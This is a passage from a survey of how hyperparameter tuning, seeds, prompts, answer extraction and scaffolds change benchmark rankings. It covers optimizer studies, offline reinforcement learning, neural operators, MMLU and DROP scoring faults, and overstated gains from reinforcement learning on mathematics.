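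A follow-up with the same lead author as the Wen study also suggests that weight decay affects the speed-up. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a speed-up of about 10% over AdamW for standard Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, including with a slightly different architecture. When they replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant, the speed-up rose to between 20 and 30%.

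Muon also seems to keep an advantage on much larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues (2025) had predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. The evidence now favors a real advantage for Muon, but its size is uncertain.

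Improvements to Muon can also depend on a badly tuned baseline. One variant weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared this variant with ordinary Muon on a tiny language model with 1.9 million active parameters. With shared settings, the variant trained 1.52 times as fast. After each version was tuned separately, the speed-up fell to 1.03×, and more than 90% of the difference in loss disappeared.

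The shared settings were worse for the baseline, ordinary Muon, than for the variant. The effect of weight decay depends mostly on its product with the learning rate, and the shared product was about five times too high for ordinary Muon but less than four times too high for the variant. The variant's small remaining advantage appeared with all four seeds and was larger in models up to eight times the size. That trend is uncertain, because Xin used only one seed for the larger models and some of those models' best settings lay outside the range searched.

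Which optimizer is ahead can also depend on the unit in the speed-up formula. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But the standard version of Muon took longer per step, so it processed data at only 34 to 47% of AdamW's rate. With equal training time, Muon was still ahead on images, but AdamW was ahead on language by 3 to 7%, measured by average loss over the run.

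These timings are for models with at most 34 million parameters. According to Wen and colleagues, good implementations on larger models reduce the extra time per step to less than 10%.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that Muon is harder to tune. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer and calculated how much worse a user's results would be if they tested only some of them. With one setting chosen at random, the expected loss was 13.7% above the best of the 23 for Muon and 7.5% above it for AdamW. With five, the figures were 1.7% and 0.4%. By the reasoning of Teja S and colleagues, this counts against Muon for a user who can test very few settings.

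Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage lasts after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular tasks. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports the opposite for 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. Using Muon for both stages gave 33.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for AdamW. These scores are averages over three fine-tuning seeds, so they do not show how much repeating the pretraining would change the results.

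Muon is now popular enough to benefit from other people's tuning. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a target loss in the least time. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that later record-holders tuned their programs heavily around Muon, so a new optimizer is unlikely to beat their times without extensive tuning.

### AlgoPerf: fixed workloads and limited tuning

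AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, specifies a tuning budget in its rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced the benchmark, and *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first competition.

AlgoPerf has eight main workloads, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting ad clicks. Each has a fixed dataset, model, target score and time limit, and the organizers run every submission on the same hardware. Competitors can choose the optimizer and a few related details, such as the batch size. For six of the eight workloads, the organizers also test every submission on a modified version, for example with a different activation function. A submission that fails on a modified version loses its score for the corresponding main workload.

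Competitors can enter under either of two tuning rules. Under the external rule, they supply one range of settings for all workloads. The organizers try five configurations from it on each workload and record the shortest time to the target. They do this five times and use the median of the five times recorded. Under the self-tuning rule, competitors cannot supply a range to search, and any tuning the program does during a run counts toward its time. These submissions get three times the time limit of those under the external rule.

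For every factor from 1 to 4, the organizers calculate the share of workloads on which a submission reached the target within that multiple of the workload's fastest time. The final score is the average of these shares, which rewards reliability more than occasional wins. A submission that is fastest on half the workloads and fails on the rest scores 0.5, while one that takes twice the fastest time on every workload scores 0.67.

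A version of Shampoo won under the external rule. On average it took 28% less time than the baseline, tuned NAdam with weight decay. It was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest submission. The self-tuning winner, Schedule Free AdamW, was the only submission to beat its baseline, taking 8% less time.

The average speed-ups are less reliable than the scores because they count a failed run as reaching the target exactly at the time limit. The CASPR Adaptive submission had the third-best average speed-up despite earning a valid time on only four of the eight workloads. On one image-classification workload, only one submission reliably reached the target, and both baselines failed. The scores also depend on which submissions are entered, since a new one can change the fastest time on a workload.

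The competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, even with only five configurations per search. A larger tuning budget might have changed the ranking. Muon was not among the ranked submissions, and none of the workloads involves pretraining a billion-parameter language model, so the results cannot show whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow.

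## How much tuning a stable ranking needs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. It might learn to make a simulated robot run, for example. Small choices in settings and code can change its score severalfold, and researchers noticed early that their rankings of algorithms were fragile. A 2026 study of more than 160,000 training runs measured how much tuning the algorithms need before their ranking becomes stable.

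### Seeds, networks and code

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four algorithms on simulated robots. In one experiment they trained TRPO, a widely used algorithm, ten times on the same running task, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a reader could have taken them for results from two different algorithms. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but *How Many Random Seeds* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

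The size of the neural network mattered even more. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TRPO and its successor PPO earned almost the same reward (2,828 and 2,790) with a small network. With a larger one, TRPO's reward rose to 2,909 and PPO's fell to 61. The larger network made PPO's behavior change about 33 times as much at each update, so PPO probably needed different settings for it.

The code made a difference too. Three versions of TRPO, run with the same hyperparameters on the running task, earned 1,939, 834 and 205.

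### The unadvertised details of PPO

TRPO and PPO are both designed to keep an agent's behavior from changing too much in one update. TRPO sets an explicit limit, while PPO clips its training objective so that larger changes bring no further benefit. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's better results.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or left out. They included rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The team trained both algorithms with and without such details, and measured the average reward on three simulated robots:

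| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison, between the first row and the last, puts PPO ahead by 470 points on Hopper. When TRPO gets the same details, PPO's lead shrinks to 47 points on Hopper and from 501 to 242 on Walker2d, and TRPO moves ahead by 224 on Humanoid. Each figure averages at least 80 runs, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain these differences.

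In this experiment, the team searched for the best combination of implementation details for TRPO but kept the standard combination for PPO, so some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from extra tuning.

PPO's details were deliberate improvements, unlike the bugs in the copies of GRU4Rec, so the only mistake was to credit clipping for the whole gain. Other researchers later examined such choices on a much larger scale, reporting more than 250,000 experiments in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020). One surprising finding was that an agent's final performance depends heavily on how it chooses actions before any training.

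### Ten algorithms, 114 datasets and up to 200 trials

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that learn from recorded behavior without trying out actions during training. Some imitate the recorded actions, while others estimate which actions lead to more reward. Each training run produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

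The team used nearly a million GPU hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half involve continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and half come from Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. The team ran all ten algorithms on the continuous-control datasets and five of them on the Atari datasets, with up to 200 trials per algorithm on each dataset. A policy scores 0 if it does no better than random actions and 1 if it matches the behavior in the recordings.

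Tuning changed the order of established algorithms. On 49 datasets, BCQ did better than IQL when the team ran the original code with the recommended settings, or the closest published ones, but IQL did better after tuning. Behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions, had often ranked near the bottom of earlier leaderboards. After tuning, it reached the middle of the continuous-control ranking, and a version that learns only from the better recordings came first on Atari.

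Omi and colleagues then asked how closely the results of a smaller search would have matched those of the full one. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but agreement with the final ranking rose more slowly. On Atari, agreement rose sharply in the first 10 to 25 trials and then stayed high, with some fluctuation, while the best score kept improving throughout the search.

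Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but warn that continuous-control rankings can still change after that. Scores level off in that range, so the recommendation is better suited to finding a good policy than to determining which of two similar algorithms is stronger.

### Why a good score comes before a reliable order

A hyperparameter search finds a good score when it gets close to the best an algorithm can do. To rank two algorithms correctly, it has to get each one's score closer to its best than the difference between their best scores.

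Suppose each algorithm's scores are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. After n random trials, an algorithm's best score is on average n ÷ (n + 1) of its maximum. If algorithm B's maximum is 1% lower than algorithm A's and both get n trials, the chance that B has the higher best score is 0.99^n ÷ 2. If B's maximum is 10% lower, the chance is 0.9^n ÷ 2.

| Trials per algorithm | Average best score, as a share of the maximum | Chance of the wrong order, 1% difference | Chance of the wrong order, 10% difference |
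|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 45% | 17% |
| 25 | 96% | 39% | 4% |
| 50 | 98% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 7% | less than 0.1% |

After 25 trials, both scores are on average 4% below the maximum. That gap is four times the smaller difference, so the ranking is little better than chance. With the larger difference, the ranking is already fairly reliable.

The example fits what Omi and colleagues found, although real scores are not spread evenly. On the 28 datasets from one family of simulated robots, seven of the ten algorithms had average scores between 1.017 and 1.035 (leaving out each algorithm's highest and lowest quarter of results), so tiny improvements can reorder them. On Atari, BCQ scored 0.05 and the other four algorithms scored between 0.84 and 0.99. Four of the ten pairs include BCQ, and even a short search is enough to order those pairs correctly. With only ten pairs, swapping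 two neighboring algorithms changes τ by 0.2, which may also explain the fluctuations on Atari.

The true ranking may take longer to find than these results suggest. Omi and colleagues measured agreement with the ranking after the full search, which could itself be wrong. In the example, even 200 trials put two very similar algorithms in the wrong order 7% of the time.

### Whether to spend computing on settings, seeds or datasets

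Running more seeds cannot make up for a poor hyperparameter search. Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied across hyperparameter settings and across random seeds for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across settings in 92% of cases, or 83% with outliers removed.

These percentages depend partly on how widely the team searched. The learning rates it tried typically ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, which includes many bad values. Among the best quarter of configurations, settings and seeds caused about the same amount of variation. A researcher therefore needs a decent search first, and then many seeds to compare well-tuned algorithms with similar scores.

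The search also has to cover the right settings. In continuous control, other settings often mattered more than the learning rate. BCQ depended most on the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, and Decision Transformer depended most on network size. Tuning only the learning rate would have put both at a disadvantage.

Even with thorough tuning, a comparison on a few datasets can rank the wrong algorithm first. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets. With 10 datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of the study's measures 25% of the time. This fell to 15% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. Many published comparisons are no larger than these subsets. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer used 12 combinations of robot and dataset for continuous control. Omi and colleagues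 found a subset of 12 datasets on which BCQ came clearly first, and a subset of 10 on which Decision Transformer clearly did.

For researchers who cannot run 25 trials per dataset, the study offers better default settings. The team gave each setting its median value among the best tenth of trials on other tasks. On 25 tasks not used to choose these values, the average score of six algorithms rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults gave about half the benefit without any search on the new task. They are a better starting point for a baseline, but the remaining gap to full tuning is far larger than the differences between many of the algorithms.

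### Retuning a neural operator on The Well

Scientists also train neural networks to predict physical systems such as flowing gas, because conventional simulations can take millions of processor hours. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of simulations for testing such networks. Its developers published results for four baselines, each trained with largely shared settings for at most 12 hours per run. They presented the results as examples, but other researchers later used them as benchmarks.

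Two of the baselines are neural operators, networks that learn to turn one physical field into another, such as the current pressure field into the pressure field a moment later. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) breaks the field into waves of different lengths and adjusts the longer ones. The TFNO is a version of the FNO with compressed weights.

Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, retuned the TFNO separately for each of 17 tasks. They tried tens of configurations per dataset, varying seven settings, and kept the 12-hour limit for each run. Their models took only one past state of the system as input, while the published baselines could take up to four. Even so, the tuned TFNO had a lower error than both published neural operators on 15 of the 17 tasks.

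The table shows seven of the tasks. A model that always predicted the average would get an error of 1. The last two columns show a published error divided by the tuned model's error, so a number above 1 means the tuned model did better.

| Task | Error of tuned TFNO | Published TFNO ÷ tuned | Best published baseline ÷ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh–Taylor instability (mixing fluids) | 0.133 | over 75 | over 75 |
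| Flow on a rotating planet | 0.003 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Sound in a maze | 0.023 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Shear flow | 0.086 | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Turbulent gas layer in two dimensions | 0.221 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Aftermath of a neutron-star merger | 0.370 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outer layers of a red supergiant | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The largest ratio reflects a failed baseline more than a good new model. On the Rayleigh–Taylor task, all four published errors were above 10, so predicting the average would have been at least ten times as accurate. For sound in a maze, the TFNO's error fell from 0.506 to 0.023, and no such failure explains that drop.

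The other two baselines are convolutional networks, a type common in image processing. On five tasks, the tuned TFNO now has a lower error than the best published result, which came from one of these networks. Pincha and colleagues warn against concluding that neural operators are better, because nobody gave the convolutional networks a similar search. The comparison would then be unfair in the other direction. One member of the team, Anima Anandkumar, also helped to develop the FNO. Each chosen configuration ran with only one seed, so the smaller differences could be noise.

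The time limit also affects the comparison. Seven of the 17 chosen models were still improving when their 12 hours ran out. For sound in a maze, the team repeated the search with a 36-hour limit. The model chosen this time was larger and had a lower learning rate. Its error was 0.0049, about 104 times lower than that of the published operators. The best published convolutional network, which had beaten the 12-hour TFNO, had a much higher error of about 0.016. But that network had only 12 hours, so a fair comparison would need to give it 36 too.

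### Weak baselines and tuned leaders in science

Researchers also compare networks for physics with conventional numerical methods, and these baselines are often weak too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared their model with a weak baseline. This removes much of the evidence for those 60 claims, though they may still be true. The review also found that researchers often leave negative results unpublished, so published articles give too favorable a picture.

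Not every published scientific model is poorly tuned, however. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the best available model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve it. The original developers had already tuned ten of these models, seven of them with a systematic search. The other ten had fixed settings.

At least one agent improved the model on every benchmark. To see how much of this was ordinary tuning, the team gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the same computing budget on six benchmarks but allowed it only to search over the existing hyperparameters. The table shows the improvement over the published model, averaged over four runs for the unrestricted agent:

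| Benchmark | Published model already tuned? | Unrestricted agent | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

On the three benchmarks with the largest gains, tuning alone achieved only about a tenth of the improvement. Most of the gain came from replacing part of the model on Mars-Bench and from changing the loss function on PFDelta. These results count against the idea that better tuning would explain most progress in scientific machine learning.

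They are weaker evidence about models that nobody has tuned. Only two of the six had fixed settings, and on those two, tuning achieved almost half of the agent's improvement. The distinction between tuning and other changes is also somewhat arbitrary, because the restricted agent could vary only the settings that the original configuration exposed.

The contrast with The Well probably comes from the different starting points. Zhong and colleagues started from the best model on each benchmark, which its developers had good reason to tune, while Pincha and colleagues started from examples that shared most of their settings across very different tasks. A leading model can therefore have little to gain from further tuning while the baselines below it have a lot. Measuring how much of its lead is real would require running the same search for those baselines, which Zhong and colleagues did not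 do.

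## Language-model scores that depend on prompts, answer parsing and sampling

A trained language model's score depends on the model, the questions and how the evaluation code marks the model's output as right or wrong. Different ways of marking have changed one model's score on the same questions by almost 20 points, and have changed which model ranks first.

### How an answer becomes a score

A language model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the prompt and repeats. If the temperature setting is zero, the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable ones more often. The top-p setting rules out the least probable tokens. A length limit stops the answer after a fixed number of tokens, even if the model has not finished.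 With agents, researchers also have to decide how to handle memory and context.

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluation code can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without generating any text. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, and code called an answer extractor looks for the chosen option in it.

These methods can disagree about a single question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, illustrates this in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* with a model that ranks the correct letter above the other three but whose most probable next token is the word "Zygote". Suppose the correct answer is C and the probabilities are as follows:

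| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Zygote | 30% |
| C | 25% |
| A | 20% |
| B | 10% |
| D | 5% |

The model's answer counts as correct if the scoring compares only the four letters, because C is the most probable of them, but as wrong if the model has to write its most probable token, which is "Zygote".

A third rule compares complete options, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. Suppose the model would follow "C" with the text of option C 60% of the time, and "A" with the text of option A 80% of the time. Complete option C then has a probability of 15% and complete option A has 16%, so this rule selects A and also marks the model wrong. The rule tends to penalize long options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. Some programs correct for this by averaging over the tokens.

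None of the rules is clearly right. Comparing only the letters helps a model that would not reply with a letter on its own, while the second rule tests knowledge and format together.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B, the top model at the time, scored much lower there on MMLU than in the paper that introduced it. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs, all of which showed the model five solved examples before each question. The original program, from the Berkeley team that developed MMLU, compares the four letters. Stanford's HELM has the model write a letter. The EleutherAI Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared complete options. The table shows six of the models:

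| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B ranked first with the Harness but third with the other two programs. LLaMA-65B's scores differed by 15 points between programs, which chance cannot explain on a test with more than 14,000 questions.

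Although the original program and HELM treat cases like "Zygote" differently, their scores differ by at most 0.024 for each of the eight models, presumably because the models almost always answered with a letter after five examples. The Harness lowered the scores of the stronger models and raised those of the weakest, which were close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its prompt also omitted the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options, so these results do not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring rule.

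Volunteers changed the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began to rerun the models. But MMLU scores from different organizations were still hard to compare a year later. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

The usual method has since changed again. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, models now answer such questions without solved examples, and the code samples the letter at temperature 0. HELM's rule is similar, but it includes solved examples that show the model how to answer with a letter. Hugging Face has archived its leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models.

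### Right answers marked wrong on DROP

The same leaderboard later added DROP, a test in which a model reads a paragraph and answers questions that require steps such as counting or sorting. The main score, F1, measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traced the low scores to two faults.

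The first was in number normalization, which rewrites numbers in a common form so that "10" matches "10.0". It worked only if an ordinary space followed the number. In one case, the correct answer was 10 and the model wrote "10", followed by a blank line and the start of another passage. The code joined "10" to the next word and failed to recognize it as a number. Later steps separated the two, but normalization had already changed the correct answer to "10.0" and left the model's as "10", so the model's answer scored zero.

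The second fault was that the code ended each answer at the first period, so a model generating 12.25 stopped at 12. A team from Zeno, an evaluation company, examined five models and found that none had correctly answered any question with a decimal answer.

Ending generation at the first period also let some answers run too long. The solved examples in the prompt led good models to follow their answer with a new passage, and the extra words before the first period lowered their scores. In the example above, the cleaned-up output contained seven different words and numbers. Even if "10" had matched, only one of the seven would have been right, giving an F1 of 2 × (1/7 × 1) ÷ (1/7 + 1), or 0.25.

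The faults therefore affected some models much more than others. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B did far worse on DROP than their other results suggested, while Yi-34B did about as well as expected. When Hugging Face cut the stored answers at the first line break and rescored them, the new scores agreed well with the models' scores on other tests.

This repair could not restore the missing decimals. In 10% of cases, the answer was a decimal and the model's output began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Hugging Face estimated that fixing this properly would require rerunning more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of processor time, much of it for DROP, so the company removed the test instead. The Harness had followed DROP's official code very closely, so using the official version would not have prevented the problem.

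### Seeds, temperature and hardware

Reasoning models write out long solutions before giving an answer, so chance and settings can affect their scores more. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Two of the sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 questions, so one more correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 percentage points.

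Scores from runs that differed only in their seed varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. Changing the temperature shifted average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p shifted them by up to 8. Higher temperatures raised peak accuracy but made results less stable. Length limits also affected scores, because a model that runs out of tokens never reaches its answer.

Published scores came from very different settings. Results for Oat-Zero, a model trained for mathematics, came from a single run at temperature 0 with a limit of 3,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek averaged 64 runs at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

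Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small tests and choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model. Using the same temperature for every model can be as unfair as using the same input window for every forecasting model. Like any hyperparameter, temperature must be tuned on validation questions kept separate from the test set.

The team also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different processors. On AIME 2024, the average score varied by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Processors can add numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the solution may then differ.

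This is weaker evidence of a lasting hardware effect than it seems. In the paper's final results, these models' AIME scores had standard deviations of roughly 5 to 8 points across seeds. With a standard deviation of 6 points, ten-run averages from five identical clusters would span about 4.4 points on average if each cluster sampled independently. Much of the observed difference could therefore come from rounding that acts like a new seed, without any cluster being consistently better.

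Companies that host open-weight models choose their own processors, software and numerical precision (how many bits store each number), so the same model could score differently on different hosts. A small test with few runs would not show whether the host or chance caused the difference.

Scores can also differ between evaluation programs. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME in one program and 17.7% in another, with the same hardware, seeds and sampling settings. The 4.5-point difference amounts to fewer than one and a half questions per run, averaged over only three seeds.

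### Starting scores that were too low

Many papers from 2025 report that reinforcement learning made a language model much better at mathematics. The usual method rewards the model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. The baseline is the model before this training.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developers or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated. The likely causes included unsuitable sampling temperatures, short length limits, and code that could not find the answer in the model's output.

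The best known of the seven is by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), *Spurious Rewards*. It found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, even when the rewards were random. Another paper trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example, with results that Baobao Algorithm Notes report in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique. The table compares the claimed gains with those that remain if the starting scores measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues replace the published ones:

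| Training | Published start | After training | Remeasured start | Published gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, rewards for format only | 49.4 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, one example | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

Only the starting score has changed in the last column, so the column is not a fair estimate of the true gain. A better prompt or temperature might have raised the trained models' scores too. Changing only one score is the same mistake as fixing a bug in one forecasting model and copying the others' old results. The table shows that the published gains are unreliable, but it can't be used to calculate how far off they are.

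Shao and colleagues addressed the differing baselines in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, and in an appendix to the paper. They tested the untrained 7B model with five prompts, including one made of meaningless Latin placeholder text:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
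| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text raised accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards. Better formatting explains only a small part of the gain, since the share of readable answers rose by about 5 points. Shao and colleagues note that other random prompts did not always help, so the gain partly reflects a lucky choice of prompt.

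They also trained the model with each prompt. Training with the first three led to similar final scores, although the starting scores differed by almost 14 points. The gain therefore depends heavily on the prompt, much more than the final score does. For example, if random rewards still led to a final score of 70.8% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, the gain would be 7.6 points instead of 21.4.

The original paper instead attributed the gains to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, the 7B model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it, and those solutions were more often correct. Training raised the share to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, and the 1.5B model's from 36.2% to 60.4%. This supports the paper's explanation, but also the critics' argument that much of the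 improvement was available without training.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept the 21.4-point figure but wrote that Qwen models can make large gains without "genuine capability improvements." They attribute the effect of random rewards to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations, that the model had seen the test problems before or that it was strong enough to benefit, and leaves the question open.

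*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives more evidence that the default format lowered the starting model's scores. Removing Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that marks the user's and the model's turns, greatly improved the starting model's accuracy. Training with the template mostly raised accuracy to the level the model had already reached without the template. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models already trained to follow instructions do worse without their templates, so leaving the template out is not a general solution.

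Some gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the starting and trained models in the same way. The originally reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points on several tests. With ten seeds, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, not a significant difference. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and also improved significantly on other tests.

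Training also clearly helped the 7B Qwen model on MATH-500, where its score rose from 64.3% to 76.9% with SimpleRL-Zoo and to 79.4% with Oat-Zero. But on AIME 2025, a newer test, Oat-Zero scored 8.8%, compared with 8.7% for the starting model.

### When training moves the answer into a box

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to put its answer in a format that the answer extractor can read. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for a runner's average speed. Before training, the model ended its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, it gave the same answer but put the letter in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first response wrong and the second right.

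Lyu ran both models on 500 science questions and scored the same outputs with several extractors:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Only in the box (two extractors) | 30.6 |
| In the box or in explicit statements in the text (Lyu's own) | 9.8 |
| In the box first, then for any letter in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The real gain is probably smaller than 9.8 points, because Lyu's extractor misses some of the original model's correct answers that the third extractor finds. The loss in the last row is also misleading, because the extractor used there looks for a format that the prompts did not request, while the trained model puts its answers in boxes.

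Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the extractors from public code but 4.0 with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. That share covers only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%. The share was 77% when other language models read a sample of the answers in place of Lyu's extractor.

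The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, because the trained models followed that instruction more often than the original models did. On free-form mathematics problems, both the original and the trained models already boxed almost all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, and format produced almost no gain with extractors that read only boxes. Boxing is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between the published and remeasured starting scores on MATH-500.

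The result may not apply to larger models. For one 32B model trained with a different method, format accounted for only 2% of the gain, with a confidence interval from −19% to 20%. The original model already boxed its answers when asked, and the trained one rarely did so without being asked.

The 82% does not apply to the SimpleRL-Zoo developers' own results, because they used a script that also reads letters in the text. Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation, but published scores could contain the same error. Lyu surveyed 18 recent model releases, which reported 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the models' training domain. At least 13 of those results came from extractors that searched the generated text for an answer.

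## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two very different scores

A language model playing a long game needs information from its earlier work, and its scaffold determines how much of that work is available to it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, a scaffold with better memory raised the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%. The choice of scaffold may also have reversed the ranking of two leading models.

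### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark made up of games, or environments, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The model picks one of at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and then sees the result. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by experimenting.

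The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

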